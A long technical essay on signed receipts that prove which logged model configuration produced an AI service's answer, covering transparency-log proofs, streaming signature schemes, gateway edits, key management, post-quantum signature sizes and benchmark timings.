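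Damage to the log would be worse than an outage. *tlog checkpoint*, the C2SP specification for tree heads, forbids a log operator from signing a tree head that conflicts with an earlier one. If Larch did this by accident, perhaps after restoring a server from an old backup, some witnesses could be left with a history that Larch couldn't continue. The IETF draft handles such failures by giving each authority a numbered series of logs. After a failure, the authority moves to the next number, and everyone treats the move as an incident to investigate. Clients should accept only a limited range of numbers, or the authority could hide an entry in a much later log that nobody reads. Larch could similarly keep one empty spare log that its clients and witnesses already know about.

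### A proof the client keeps

The proof for entry 7,311 is the same for every answer that uses the same tree head, so a client that makes 10,000 requests a day doesn't need to receive it 10,000 times. Larch can send only the receipt, because the entry number, tree size and root hash are enough to identify the proof. A client that doesn't have the proof yet fetches and verifies it, then records that this entry hash belongs under this root. For later answers, it compares the receipt's values with that record and checks the receipt's signature.

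A client that has stored the proof can verify as much offline as one that receives the full proof each time. Without the proof, the client can verify only that Larch signed the reference. A client won't yet have the proof when it receives the first answer from a new configuration, so it can either hold the answer back until the proof arrives or show it and complete the check a moment later.

Storing proofs helps only if the references don't keep changing. If every receipt used the newest tree head, each entry Larch added, even one for an unrelated customer, would force all clients to fetch new proofs for configurations that hadn't changed. Larch could choose one tree head a day and use it for all receipts, with full proofs for any configuration launched since. The earliest date would be less precise, however, because the root hash would show only that Larch signed the receipt after that day's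 tree head, not how long after.

Merkle Tree Certificates have a similar feature. An authority periodically declares the current size of its log a landmark, such as once an hour. Browsers download the corresponding hashes in the background, after someone (possibly the browser's own update service) has checked that they agree with what the cosigners saw. A website can then present a certificate that contains an inclusion proof and no signatures. With hourly landmarks and certificates that last seven days, a browser would store at most 338 hashes per authority. If the browser has missed its updates, the website sends the version with cosignatures instead. Browsers store only these hashes because they encounter millions of certificates. Larch's clients can store the finished proofs because they see the same few configurations repeatedly.

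If an outside company hosted the log, fetching a proof from it would reveal which configuration the client uses. For a configuration built for one customer, that would identify the customer. To avoid this, the client can get its proofs from Larch, which learns almost nothing new because it has already seen the request. The client can also download the hashes of all 10,000 entries (about 320 kilobytes) and build every proof itself.

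### A signing key in the configuration entry

If each configuration had its own signing key, and the log listed which key belonged to which configuration, the signature alone would be enough to find the right entry. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, describes a suitable record called a deployment attestation. The provider signs one whenever it installs a model on a service. The attestation contains a deployment identifier, the model's name, a hash of the deployed weights, a statement from the hardware, and the public key for verifying the deployment's signed answers. The deployment's key lasts for days or weeks, and the provider signs the attestation with a longer-lived key.

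Under Sharif's draft, the provider publishes these keys in a file on its website, not in a public log, so it could show different users different files. The provider also removes old keys from the file after a recommended 30 days, and then only its archive has them. Larch could fix both problems by putting the attestation, or at least its hash and the public key, in the configuration log.

Larch couldn't put the key in entry 7,311, though, because that entry dates from August and Larch signed the lease answer with a key from the fourth quarter. Since nobody can edit an old entry, Larch would have to add a key entry that contains the new public key and refers back to 7,311. The draft recommends using a separate key for each running copy of a model and changing it at least once a month. With 50 configurations running in 20 copies each, that means at least 1,000 key entries a month.

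Once a client has a key entry, the configuration entry and proofs for both, it can check offline which configuration Larch assigned to the key that made a signature. It still has to get those proofs in one of the ways already described, so a logged key replaces the entry number in the receipt but not the proof. Separate keys limit the damage from theft, because a thief with one key can forge answers from only one configuration. But a client that relies on a stored key can't detect the theft until it goes online and finds an entry that revokes the key.

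The scheme fails when two configurations share a key. Suppose Larch's servers use the same key for entry 7,311 and for entry 7,305, which records the smaller fallback model. A valid signature then shows only that one of the two models answered, and after a complaint Larch could name whichever model suited it. Keeping the entry number in the signed receipt removes the ambiguity, and the client can require the key to match that number. Sharif's signature similarly covers the deployment's identifier and the weight hash.

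Monitors can also search the log for repeated keys, so the rule against reusing keys is one of the few rules for a configuration log that outsiders can check without access to secret files. But monitors can't detect a private key that Larch has copied to a server running a different configuration. Preventing that requires hardware that creates the key and never releases it.

### Logging the receipts themselves

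In all four designs, the log contains configurations and users keep their own receipts. Larch could also log the receipts, which would help show when it signed each one and whether it has since deleted any from its records.

The SCITT framework offers the most direct way to link a receipt to the log. Larch would send each receipt to an outside transparency service, which would add it to a log and return a signed inclusion proof. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a standard format for such proofs. Mih (2026) argues in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* that the cost and delay of registering every record with an outside service make this impractical even for a producer of thousands of records a day, and that it is unacceptable when the records are private.

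In Mih's alternative, the producer keeps the log and publishes only its tree heads. Larch would add the hash of each receipt as soon as it signed the receipt. If it waited until the evening to assemble the log, it could leave out embarrassing receipts and nobody could tell. At a declared interval, such as every ten minutes, Larch would sign a tree head for the whole log so far and send it to witnesses. A ten-minute interval would produce 144 tree heads a day, however many questions Larch answered.

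The main benefit is independent evidence of when Larch signed a receipt. The root hash in the receipt already shows the earliest time Larch could have signed it, and the first witnessed tree head that covers the receipt shows the latest. With a ten-minute interval, Larch could backdate a receipt by about ten minutes plus the witness's response time.

The log also provides some evidence of omission. Larch can't remove or reorder receipts once witnesses have signed a tree head that covers them, and if a tree head doesn't arrive on time, the witnesses know that something is wrong. A user whose receipt is missing from the log can show that Larch left it out if the receipt includes a commitment to log it. The user has to check later whether Larch kept that commitment, because no user will wait ten minutes for an answer. Mih states that the log can't show that a producer added every record or kept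 only one log, so if Larch never logged a receipt and its owner never checks, the omission stays hidden.

Larch would need to choose its witnesses carefully, because a SCITT service can register a tree head as an ordinary signed statement without comparing it with the previous one. Registration then confirms when the tree head existed, but not that it continues the same history. Mih reserves the claim of a continuous history for witnesses that compare each tree head with the last one they accepted.

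Larch has to store at least one hash per answer, or 32 gigabytes a day for a billion answers, and keep enough of the log to produce proofs years later. The log reveals less than a public log of receipts would, but its size still shows how many answers Larch gives every ten minutes. Mih suggests hiding this number with dummy entries if it is sensitive. Nobody can guess a receipt from its hash, since each receipt contains a random nonce. If a user asks Larch to delete a conversation, Larch can erase the text and the receipt, but the hash has to stay.

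### Which link to use

A full proof is the safest default because it works for a client that has only its list of trusted keys. Larch can reduce repetition by letting clients state in each request which tree head they last verified. It then sends a short reference to clients that are up to date and a full proof to the rest.

| Client | Recommended link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | stored proofs, fetched in the background | the app uses few configurations and can fetch most proofs before it needs them |
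| Company system that makes many requests | a full proof when a configuration first appears, then references | it can store proofs, and repeating them would be wasteful |
| Short-lived script with no storage | a full proof every time | it has nowhere to keep one |
| Auditor or legal archive | a full proof saved with each answer, plus logged receipts if dates may be disputed | Larch may be gone or uncooperative when someone needs the evidence |
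| Client of a model inside a TEE | a logged key for each configuration, with a full or stored proof | the hardware can tie the key to the program that uses it |

Clients should accept a promise only as a marked emergency exception, and only if their software will check later that it was kept. A client that can't check later, such as a short-lived script, should treat the answer as having no receipt.

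## Signing responses in a live service

Larch can prepare most of a receipt before the model starts writing. It knows the entry, its hash, the tree size and the root hash as soon as it deploys a configuration, and it can add the nonce and the request hash when the question arrives. It can't finish the response hash until the answer is complete. Larch streams its answers, sending a few words at a time as the model produces them, and the headers of a web response (the lines of metadata in front of the content) go out before any of the text exists. Larch can therefore sign the whole answer only at the end, when the user has already read most of it.

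Larch could sign the complete answer before showing any of it, but if the answer took 40 seconds to write, the user would look at an empty screen the whole time. Two proposals from 2026 let the provider stream the answer instead, and they differ in what the provider signs during the stream.

### A hash chain over the stream

In AEX, which Guan published in March 2026, each piece of a streamed answer is a chunk in JSON, the text format of named fields that most AI services use. The provider hashes every chunk together with its position and folds the result into a running hash:

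```
r        = SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1" | request)
e        = the same hash for the rewritten request, or r if nobody rewrote it
chain_0  = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" | r | e)
H_i      = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" | i | chunk_i)
chain_i  = SHA-256(chain_(i-1) | H_i)
```

The request part includes the client's nonce, and positions start at 1. The labels in quotation marks stop anyone from presenting a hash made for one purpose as one made for another. After n chunks, the provider signs chain_n and the number of chunks and attaches the signature to the last chunk.

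Suppose the answer about the lease arrives in three chunks, "You may", "not" and "sublet." Dropping the second would reverse the advice. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy version. The chunks have the values 3, 5 and 8, and H_i is i times the value of chunk i. The chain starts with chain_0 = 42, and each later chain_i is the last two digits of 7 × chain_(i-1) + H_i.

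| Chunks the client receives | chain_1 | chain_2 | chain_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You may / not / sublet. | 97 | 89 | 47 |
| You may / sublet. | 97 | 95 | none |
| You may / sublet. / not | 97 | 95 | 80 |

Larch signed 47 and a count of three. The client that lost a chunk ends with 95 and a count of two, and the client that received two chunks in the wrong order ends with 80. Anyone could find a replacement chunk that brings the toy chain back to 47, but nobody can do that with SHA-256. Because the chain starts from the request, the same three chunks in reply to a different request would also give a different result.

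The provider can also sign the running hash partway through. Guan calls these interim signatures checkpoints, but they are unrelated to a log's tree heads. If Larch signs every 50 chunks and the connection breaks after chunk 130, the client still has Larch's signature for the first 100. If someone changes chunk 20, the client finds out at chunk 50. The client can't verify any chunks until the first interim signature arrives.

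### A signature before the first word

Flores fills that gap in the AIRP draft of August 2026 by having the provider sign twice. The provider sends the first signature, called a pre-seal, in the headers. It covers the provider's name, the model, the key identifier, the client's nonce, the request hash and the time. The final signature covers the same kinds of fields plus the text and its length, and the provider sends it as the last event of the stream before the end marker. The fields in both must match, except for the time, and the shared nonce stops anyone from pairing the pre-seal of one exchange with the final signature of another. The signed data also starts with a different version line for each signature, so a pre-seal can't pass for a signature that covers the text.

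| Problem | AEX | AIRP |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong provider or withdrawn key | at the first interim signature, or at the end | before any text appears |
| Request changed on the way | at the first interim signature, or at the end | before any text appears |
| Text changed, dropped or reordered | at the next interim signature, or at the end | at the end |
| Connection lost | the client keeps a signed beginning if it received an interim signature | the client knows who was answering but has no signature for the text |

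Larch should send a first signature that includes the entry and the tree head. The user's software can then check the inclusion proof before it displays anything, and reject a configuration it doesn't accept without retracting a partial answer. Interim signatures are worth adding only for clients that act on an unfinished answer. An ordinary app can follow the rule for signed gateway records in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026), showing the text as it arrives but taking no irreversible action until the final signature passes verification.

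The client must also reject any text that arrives after the final signature. Flores warns that a program could stop hashing at that point, report a valid signature, and then display the unsigned text.

Both designs are at an early stage. Guan tested AEX against a simulated provider. Flores's software can create and check final signatures, but not the first ones. Flores originally posted the proposal as *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), which had no working group behind it. The IETF's Datatracker lists it as an individual draft that the AIRP version has since replaced. The IETF (2026) also lists a patent disclosure that Flores filed on 3 August for the earlier draft, so a company that plans to use the design should check the licence first.

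### Exact bytes or canonical JSON

Two JSON texts can hold the same data but differ in spacing, field order, or how they write a number (1 or 1.0). Software that reads a message and writes it out again often changes these details, and any change to the bytes changes the hash. Guan therefore hashes canonical JSON, a version rewritten according to fixed rules, which the signer and the client each produce for themselves. This fails if a message repeats a field name, because the message then has no single correct reading.

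Flores prefers signing exact bytes, so that two programs can't disagree about how to rewrite a message. For a complete response, the signature covers the body after any decompression. For a stream, it covers the joined text of all the events. The provider publishes a rule, called a content binding, that specifies which fields count as text.

A third option is a general standard for web traffic, *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421) by Backman, Richer and Sporny, which defines how to sign a chosen list of headers and other parts of a message. The signature can't cover the body directly, so the sender puts a hash of the body into a Content-Digest header and signs that header. The recipient has to check both the signature and the hash. A response signature can also cover parts of the request, but it covers the request's body only if the client sent a Content-Digest too.

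The three methods react differently to what a gateway does:

| Change by a gateway | AEX | AIRP, streamed | AIRP, complete response | HTTP Message Signatures, complete response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites spacing or field order | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Merges two chunks | fails | passes | does not arise | does not arise |
| Compresses the response | passes | passes | passes | fails |
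| Alters a tool call | fails | passes | fails | fails |

The last row shows a serious gap in Flores's draft. Its two content bindings cover only the assistant's text, not tool calls, which are the model's instructions to run a program or contact a service. Wang and Tian cite a measurement of 428 commodity routers for AI requests that found malicious code injected into returned tool calls. A streamed response altered this way would still pass under either binding.

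Larch could publish its own binding that hashes text and tool calls in the order it served them. It would join neighbouring pieces of the same kind, then label each joined piece with its kind and length. Without those labels, a gateway could move words from the text into a tool call and leave the hash unchanged. The labelled hash stays the same when a gateway merges chunks or rewrites JSON, so it is the best choice for a service that customers reach through many gateways.

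HTTP Message Signatures suit a service that sends only complete responses, but they work badly for streams because the signature has to follow the text. HTTP allows headers after the body, known as trailers, but intermediaries may drop them, and Backman and colleagues recommend against putting signatures there. Flores concedes that the standard could handle complete responses, but chose a single construction for those and streams so that implementers wouldn't need two pieces of checking code that fail in different ways.

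### Gateways that change the request or the answer

Guan's three modes for choosing which parts of a request the hash covers differ as follows:

| Mode | What the request hash covers | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| full | every field except AEX's own | a direct connection to the provider |
| top_level_exclude | every field except those the client names | a gateway that adds a tracking number |
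| top_level_include | only the fields the client names, and which of them were absent | a gateway that adds many fields, when the client cares about only a few |

None of these modes helps when a gateway adds system text. They select whole fields, and a typical chat request keeps all its messages, including the system text, in one field. Leaving out that field would also leave out the user's question.

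A gateway that changes a request has to sign a record of the change. Suppose a reseller adds a paragraph of house style to the lease question, which changes the request hash from A to B. The reseller signs a record containing its name, both hashes, a label for the policy it applied and a key identifier, and sends it to Larch over a private channel. Larch verifies the record and signs a final statement that lists A as the hash of the original request and B as the hash of the request the model answered. The nonce and the mode stay the same at every step, because otherwise a gateway could switch to a narrower mode that hides its change.

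Changes to the answer work in the opposite direction. If the reseller removes names and addresses from Larch's answer, Larch signs the hash of the original, and the reseller signs a record linking that hash to the hash of the edited version, then adds the last signature. Each record also states whether the answer was streamed or complete, since the same text gives different hashes in the two forms. The client can confirm that the hashes match from one record to the next, but it never sees the removed text.

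Redaction also delays verification for the user. Guan forbids interim signatures once a gateway edits the answer, since they would describe a stream that the user didn't receive, so the client can't confirm any of the text until the end. Larch should put its whole receipt inside its own signed record, because the reseller can't vouch for the entry number.

### Where the signing key sits

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
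|---|---|---|
| Memory of each model server | needs no extra network call | an intruder on one server can copy its key |
| Central signing service | Larch has one system to guard and can count every signature | an outage stops all receipts, and the service can't tell whether a server reports the right entry |
| Hardware security module, a device that signs but never releases its key | nobody can copy the key | an intruder can still request signatures |
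| TEE around the model | the key belongs to one identified program | every restart creates a new key, which Larch then has to publish |

A combination of long-lived and short-lived keys works best for Larch. A hardware module holds the long-lived key and uses it only to certify a short-lived key for each model server, so the module isn't involved in individual answers. If Larch uses a central signing service instead, its deployment system should send the service the entry number for each server, so that the service can reject any other number.

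Clients also need a way to check that a key belongs to Larch. Under AEX, they download a list of public keys from a fixed address on the signer's website and accept it only if they already trust that signer. In Flores, a third-party registrar publishes a signed register of providers and their keys. Each provider also puts a hash of its keys in its own domain's DNS records, so a dishonest registrar can't add its own key unnoticed. Larch's log can also hold the keys.

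The program *llm_sign* avoids new infrastructure by signing with the key that already secures the provider's website. The client checks the website's certificate as a browser would, and a provider running vLLM can turn the feature on with a few settings, though only for complete responses. Tsyrulnikov's draft forbids this reuse. It allows a receipt key to sign only receipts, so that nobody can mistake a signature made for another purpose for a receipt. A practical problem is that website keys usually sit on servers at the edge of the network, which don't have information about which configuration produced the answer.

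Inside a TEE, the hardware can certify the key. The program creates a key pair, keeps the private half, and puts the public half (or a hash that covers it) into the statement that the hardware signs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this to a system that scores grant applications and creates a new key for every session.

Some providers already sign parts of their responses. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the blocks that contain Claude's reasoning, and Google attaches signatures to Gemini's function calls. The client returns these signatures with its next request. Callers can't interpret either kind, and as of May 2026 Anthropic had not published how it replaces its signing keys, so these signatures can't serve as receipts.

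### Replacing and revoking keys

Larch would replace a key in four steps:

1. It publishes the new public key while it continues to sign with the old one.
2. It waits until clients have replaced their saved copies of the key list. Flores recommends that a register expire after 3,600 seconds, so an hour is enough.
3. It starts signing with the new key.
4. It marks the old key as retired, with a date no earlier than the last signature made with it.

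Long answers complicate the third and fourth steps. Both signatures on an AIRP stream must name the same key, so a server has to finish each answer with the key it started with. If Larch retires the old key at noon and an answer that began at 11:58 ends at 12:03, clients will reject the answer's final signature.

A stolen key needs faster action. Larch marks it as compromised, and clients stop accepting it when they next fetch the register, at most an hour later under the recommended limit. A client that can't fetch a new register must not fall back on an expired one, because an attacker could then keep using a stolen key by blocking the download. But this rule also makes clients reject genuine responses when the register is down for more than an hour.

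Since reporting a key stolen voids all its signatures, a provider could disown an embarrassing answer by falsely reporting a theft. Outsiders can't tell whether a reported theft is real. Flores advises clients to save the result of their check along with the register they used. A witnessed log of receipt hashes would be stronger evidence, because it could show that a receipt existed before the supposed theft, so clients could continue to accept that receipt.

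### How the server knows what it is running

The entry number is only as reliable as the process that supplies it. If engineers type it into a settings file, someone will eventually update the model and forget to change the file.

Deriving the number from what the server loads is safer. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the server hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every later signed statement, so the hashing adds no delay to individual answers. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) adds two rules for a model in a TEE. The server reports that it is not ready while the model is loading, and afterwards it refuses any request that would overwrite the model.

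At startup, Larch's server could hash the weights, prompt, filter and tool definitions, compare the hashes with those in log entry 7,311, and refuse traffic if anything differs. It would then keep the same entry number until it shuts down, so a new prompt would require a new entry and a restart.

Many services run the filter or the router on separate machines, which a startup check on the model server can't reach. Each of those components should report the hash of its settings with every request it handles, and the signer should issue a receipt only if all the hashes match the log entry.

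### Retries, caches and changes during a conversation

If a server fails before it has sent any text, another can take over without the user noticing. Wang and Tian's gateway allows a switch only at this stage, and its signed record lists each attempt and how it ended. Once the user has received some text, a failure ends the response without a final signature, so an answer that one model began and another finished can't pass as the work of a single model.

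Sending a first signature in the headers makes it harder for another server to take over the request, because the signature commits Larch to a log entry and a key, and each of Larch's servers has its own key. Larch should therefore hold the headers until the first words are ready. This doesn't delay the text, and if a server fails while reading a 40-page lease, another can still take over and sign with its own key.

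The nonce rules out shared caches of signed answers, but Larch's servers may still store partial computations for prompts that begin the same way. They should index these by entry number, or an answer signed for a new configuration could use computations from the old one.

Configurations will also change in the middle of conversations. Suppose Larch moves a user from entry 7,311 to a new entry, 10,000, between the fifth question and the sixth. Servers that run the old configuration finish the answers they have started and accept no new questions. The sixth receipt correctly lists entry 10,000 and a later tree head, but the user may want a warning about the change. A customer who tested only entry 7,311 should be able to specify it in the request and receive an error if Larch no longer serves it.

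Keeping a conversation on one configuration is harder when Larch stores the history, because any server might continue the conversation. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that encrypts stored conversations and releases the key only to a server that runs the expected software. Larch could release the key only to servers that run a logged configuration the customer has approved.

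Stored history also weakens the request hash. If a client sends only its newest message instead of the whole conversation, the hash covers only that message. Each receipt should then include the hash of the previous receipt.

### Faults and how they show up

Judging by how the designs work, these faults are the likeliest:

| Fault | What Larch or its users notice |
|---|---|
| A gateway merges or splits chunks | under AEX, every streamed answer through that gateway fails, while direct connections pass |
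| A gateway rewrites the JSON of complete responses | exact-byte hashes fail and canonical hashes pass |
| A gateway holds back a whole stream before forwarding it | short answers pass, but the first signature on a long answer arrives more than five minutes old and fails |
| A server's clock is wrong | all receipts from that server fail the time check |
| Larch signs with a new key too early | clients report an unknown key, and the errors stop within about an hour |
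| Larch retires an old key too early | only answers that were in progress at the time fail |
| A cache reuses a signed answer | the nonce doesn't match |
| The stream breaks off | the first signature is valid and the final one is missing |
| Someone changes a prompt on a running server without a new entry | nothing, because every check passes |

Only the last fault leaves users with a false receipt and no warning. Larch can catch it by having each server rehash its live prompt, filter and tool settings every few minutes and stop signing if the hashes no longer match the log entry.

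## What receipts cost in bytes and time

The receipt for the lease answer takes 700 bytes as printed, mostly because hexadecimal uses two characters for every byte. The same fields take 271 bytes in a compact binary form. A client that has never seen the configuration also needs the proof, which brings the total to 939 bytes. These figures assume Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures.

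| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Version | 1 |
| Log name | 28 |
| Entry number, tree size and time, 8 each | 24 |
| Entry, root, request and response hashes, 32 each | 128 |
| Client nonce | 16 |
| Key identifier | 10 |
| Larch's signature on the receipt | 64 |
| **Short form, for a client that has stored the proof** | **271** |
| 14 proof hashes, 32 each | 448 |
| Larch's signature on the tree head, with a 4-byte key identifier | 68 |
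| Two cosignatures, 76 each | 152 |
| **Full form** | **939** |

A cosignature is 12 bytes longer than a bare signature because it includes a key identifier and a timestamp. The proof doesn't repeat the log's name, size and root hash, since the receipt already contains them.

Larch could shorten the receipt by 46 bytes, to 225, by using four-byte codes for the log and the key and leaving out the nonce, which the client already has. Anyone who saved the receipt as evidence would then have to save the nonce separately. Leaving out the request and response hashes would save another 64 bytes. The client would recompute them before checking the signature, much as a browser does with an SCT, but if the check failed, the client couldn't tell whether someone had changed the question or the answer. Neither change seems worth the trouble when both together would save only 110 bytes.

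Text encoding matters more. In the C2SP text format, the proof for entry 7,311 takes about 1,130 bytes, so the printed receipt and its proof come to about 1.8 KB, nearly twice the binary size. Guan writes each hash as the label "sha256:" and 64 hexadecimal characters, which turns 32 bytes into 71. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes. If Larch packs the fields in binary and then encodes the result in base64, the short form takes 364 bytes and the full form 1,252.

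These sizes hardly change as the log grows. If Larch's log grew 1,000 times larger, to 10 million entries, a proof would need 24 hashes instead of 14, which would add 320 bytes.

Tsyrulnikov says an AIR receipt, which is also binary and signed with Ed25519, is typically under 1 KB. Its hashes, hardware measurements, identifier and signature take up at least 352 bytes. The short form is the fairer comparison, because an AIR receipt contains only a hash of the hardware's attestation document, and the client has to fetch the document itself separately. Under the draft, clients should also reject anything over 65,536 bytes, so that nobody can overload them with enormous receipts. Larch's clients could use the same limit.

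### A billion receipts a day

A 300-word answer contains about 1,800 bytes of text, and a full receipt is about half that size. If Larch streams the answer in 200 chunks, each with 200 bytes of JSON around the text, the answer takes up about 42 KB and the full receipt adds 2%. The 40-page lease that the user uploaded contains roughly 120 KB of text.

The second signature on a streamed answer adds only 72 bytes, including its timestamp, because the client already has most of the other fields.

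For a billion complete responses a day, short receipts take up 271 GB and full ones 939 GB. Spread evenly over the day, that is 25 and 87 megabits per second respectively, and a single fast office connection could carry either. If Larch archives every short receipt and one copy of each proof, it needs about 99 TB of storage a year, compared with 657 TB for the text of the answers.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

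A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public key. Nobody has built one yet, so an app that checks a receipt on arrival is safe for now. But a receipt kept as evidence could become unreliable, because if such a machine exists in 2036, anyone who has it could forge a Larch receipt dated 2026, and Larch could dismiss a genuine one as a forgery.

The usual replacement is ML-DSA, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2024. Its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, has 1,312-byte public keys and 2,420-byte signatures. The current text of *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends it for new witnesses, which raises a cosignature from 76 bytes to 2,432. The full form contains four signatures, so it grows to about 10 KB:

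| What the client already has | Ed25519 | FN-DSA-512 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof (short form) | 271 | 873 | 2,627 |
| The tree head and its signatures, but not the proof for this entry | 719 | 1,321 | 3,075 |
| Neither (full form) | 939 | 3,347 | 10,363 |

Caching therefore helps much more with ML-DSA. A client that makes 10,000 requests a day would download 104 MB of full receipts or 26 MB of short ones. The middle row suits a client that gets responses from many configurations, because one stored tree head works for all of them and each new proof is only 448 bytes. Caching can't remove the last 2,420 bytes, because they are the signature on the response itself.

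At a billion responses a day, full ML-DSA receipts would use less than one gigabit per second on average. Their size is more likely to be a problem in the HTTP headers, where Larch puts its first signature. A full receipt takes up almost 14 KB in base64, but nginx, a common proxy, reserves only 4 or 8 KB for a response's headers by default. Larch should instead send long proofs as the first event of the stream, so the client can still check them before it displays any text.

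Smaller post-quantum signatures exist, but none is ready for this job. Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do* compares the candidates:

- FN-DSA-512 has 666-byte signatures, but signing relies on floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement without leaking the private key through small differences in timing. Its standard was still unpublished at the time of the comparison.
- SQIsign needs only 148 bytes but takes about 300 times as long to sign as ML-DSA-44.
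- UOV needs only 96 bytes, but its public key takes up about 66 KB. That would be awkward for Larch's many short-lived server keys. It could suit a few witnesses whose keys come with the client's software.
- One version of LMS, an older standard, has 1,112-byte signatures, but each key can make only about a million of them. At a billion answers a day, Larch would use up a key in 86 seconds.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that relays web traffic, concludes that the newer schemes will arrive too late for the first migration. It is adopting ML-DSA and aims for full post-quantum security by 2029. AIR would need a new version to switch to ML-DSA, because Tsyrulnikov's draft allows only one algorithm, to prevent an attacker from making a client accept a weaker one.

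### What the user waits for

Logging and cosigning take about a second, but they happen before any user is waiting. If the configuration changes a hundred times a day, Larch needs only a hundred rounds of cosigning, even for a billion answers.

While a user waits, Larch only has to hash and sign. Hashing the lease takes a quarter of a millisecond at an assumed 500 MB per second. Larch can hash the answer as it streams and make the first signature while the model processes the question.

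*ed25519 wasm signatures* (2026), published with a new signing library, measured signing speeds on an Apple M4 processor. The programs ran as WebAssembly, a portable format that works in browsers. They signed 128-byte messages, compared with the 207 bytes of fields that Larch signs.

| Scheme | Sign one message | Verify one signature | One processor core's time for a billion signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
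| Ed25519 | 15.1 µs | 49.1 µs | 4.2 hours |
| ML-DSA-44, faster library | 135.5 µs | 23.3 µs | 1.6 days |
| ML-DSA-44, slower library | 706 µs | 91.7 µs | 8.2 days |
| RSA-2048 | 3,210 µs | 171 µs | 37 days |

The last column is calculated from the first. Even with ML-DSA and two signatures per answer, Larch would need the equivalent of three or four cores running all day, plus spare capacity for busy hours. RSA-2048 is an older scheme that many websites still use, so a provider that signs receipts with its website's key could end up using the slowest scheme in the table.

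Some ML-DSA signatures take much longer than average because the signer discards any candidate signature that would reveal something about the private key and tries again. According to PQShield's *Benchmarking ML-DSA* (2026), a single signature can take up to 20 times the average. On the M4 that would be about 2.7 milliseconds. That delay doesn't matter to someone reading an answer, though it does in a car's control unit, one of PQShield's examples.

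To check a full receipt, the client has to verify four signatures and compute about 15 hashes. Verifying the signatures takes about 0.2 milliseconds with Ed25519 and 0.1 with the faster ML-DSA library. But Project Eleven's *Surprises while verifying post-quantum signatures on a MacBook* found that ML-DSA-44 was slower than Ed25519 when the test started from encoded keys and signatures. It took 89 µs, about 60 of them for decoding, compared with 36 µs for Ed25519. A client that decodes Larch's public key once and keeps the result should avoid much of the decoding time.

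Downloading the receipt can take longer than checking it. At 10 megabits per second, a full ML-DSA receipt takes about 8 milliseconds to arrive, and an Ed25519 receipt takes less than 1 millisecond.

### What the AEX benchmark measured

The speeds above are for signatures alone. Guan timed a complete exchange in AEX, with a gateway, two proxies and a simulated provider all on one Ubuntu machine. The simulated provider returned fixed answers, so no model ran. After three warm-up runs, Guan recorded 20 runs of each of five scenarios, and all 100 passed verification.

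| Scenario | Median verification | Median time to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | 0.495 ms | 2.287 ms |
| Stream with an interim signature | 0.843 ms | 243.371 ms |
| Request rewritten by two proxies | 0.952 ms | 2.609 ms |
| Complete response edited by a proxy | 0.710 ms | 2.225 ms |
| Stream edited by a proxy | 1.491 ms | 243.028 ms |

The streams took so long because the simulator paused twice for 120 milliseconds to make the interim steps visible. Verification took at least ten times as long as a bare Ed25519 check, probably because it also rewrote JSON into canonical form and fetched keys. The software didn't cache keys between runs, so the rewritten request required three key downloads each time. A normal client would already have the keys, though the first download would take far longer over a real network than it did on one machine.

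The benchmark makes it plausible that verification takes a millisecond or two. It isn't enough to predict the delay in production, because it involved no real network, competing traffic or model. Guan reports medians but not the slowest runs, which users are more likely to notice. Guan also reports no matching runs without AEX, so we can't tell how much of the 2.287 milliseconds the receipt added. Guan calls the figures a sanity check on one prototype.

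### One signature for many answers

Larch could also sign answers in batches. Each server sends the hash of its finished receipt to a central service, which collects the hashes for 100 milliseconds, builds a Merkle tree from them and signs the root. Each client then gets that signature and an inclusion proof for its own receipt.

A longer wait means fewer signatures, a trade-off that the IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates leaves to each certificate authority. For Larch, with a billion answers spread evenly over the day, it looks like this:

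| Batch interval | Answers per batch | Signatures a day | Proof size | Average added wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batching | 1 | 1 billion | none | none |
| 10 ms | 116 | 8.6 million | 224 bytes | 5 ms |
| 100 ms | 1,157 | 864,000 | 352 bytes | 50 ms |
| 1 second | 11,574 | 86,400 | 448 bytes | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 hour | 41.7 million | 24 | 832 bytes | 30 minutes |

Batch signing works only if the servers pool their answers. If Larch has 1,000 servers, each finishes only about 12 answers a second, so a server that made its own batch every 100 milliseconds would have only about one answer in each. With pooling, a crash of the central service leaves a whole batch unsigned. The length of the proof also reveals roughly how many answers Larch produced in that interval.

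Batching saves computing time, but it saves bytes only when several receipts share a signature. With a 100-millisecond interval, a single ML-DSA receipt grows from 2,627 bytes to 2,987, because the client also needs the 352-byte proof and 8 bytes for the receipt's position and the batch size. A company that gets 100 answers from the same batch can download the signature once, and its receipts then average about 590 bytes.

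The hourly landmarks in the IETF draft take sharing further. With ML-DSA-44, the signature on an ordinary certificate and its two SCTs total 7,260 bytes. The draft estimates that a certificate based on a landmark needs only a 736-byte proof, even with 4.4 million certificates an hour. Landmarks suit AI receipts less well, because a website can wait an hour for its smaller certificate but someone reading an answer wants it checked immediately.

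With Ed25519, Larch has little reason to batch, because batching would save only about four hours of one core's time a day. Batching helps if the private key is stored in slow hardware. A security module that made 1,000 signatures a second couldn't keep up with 11,574 answers a second, but it could easily sign ten batches a second.

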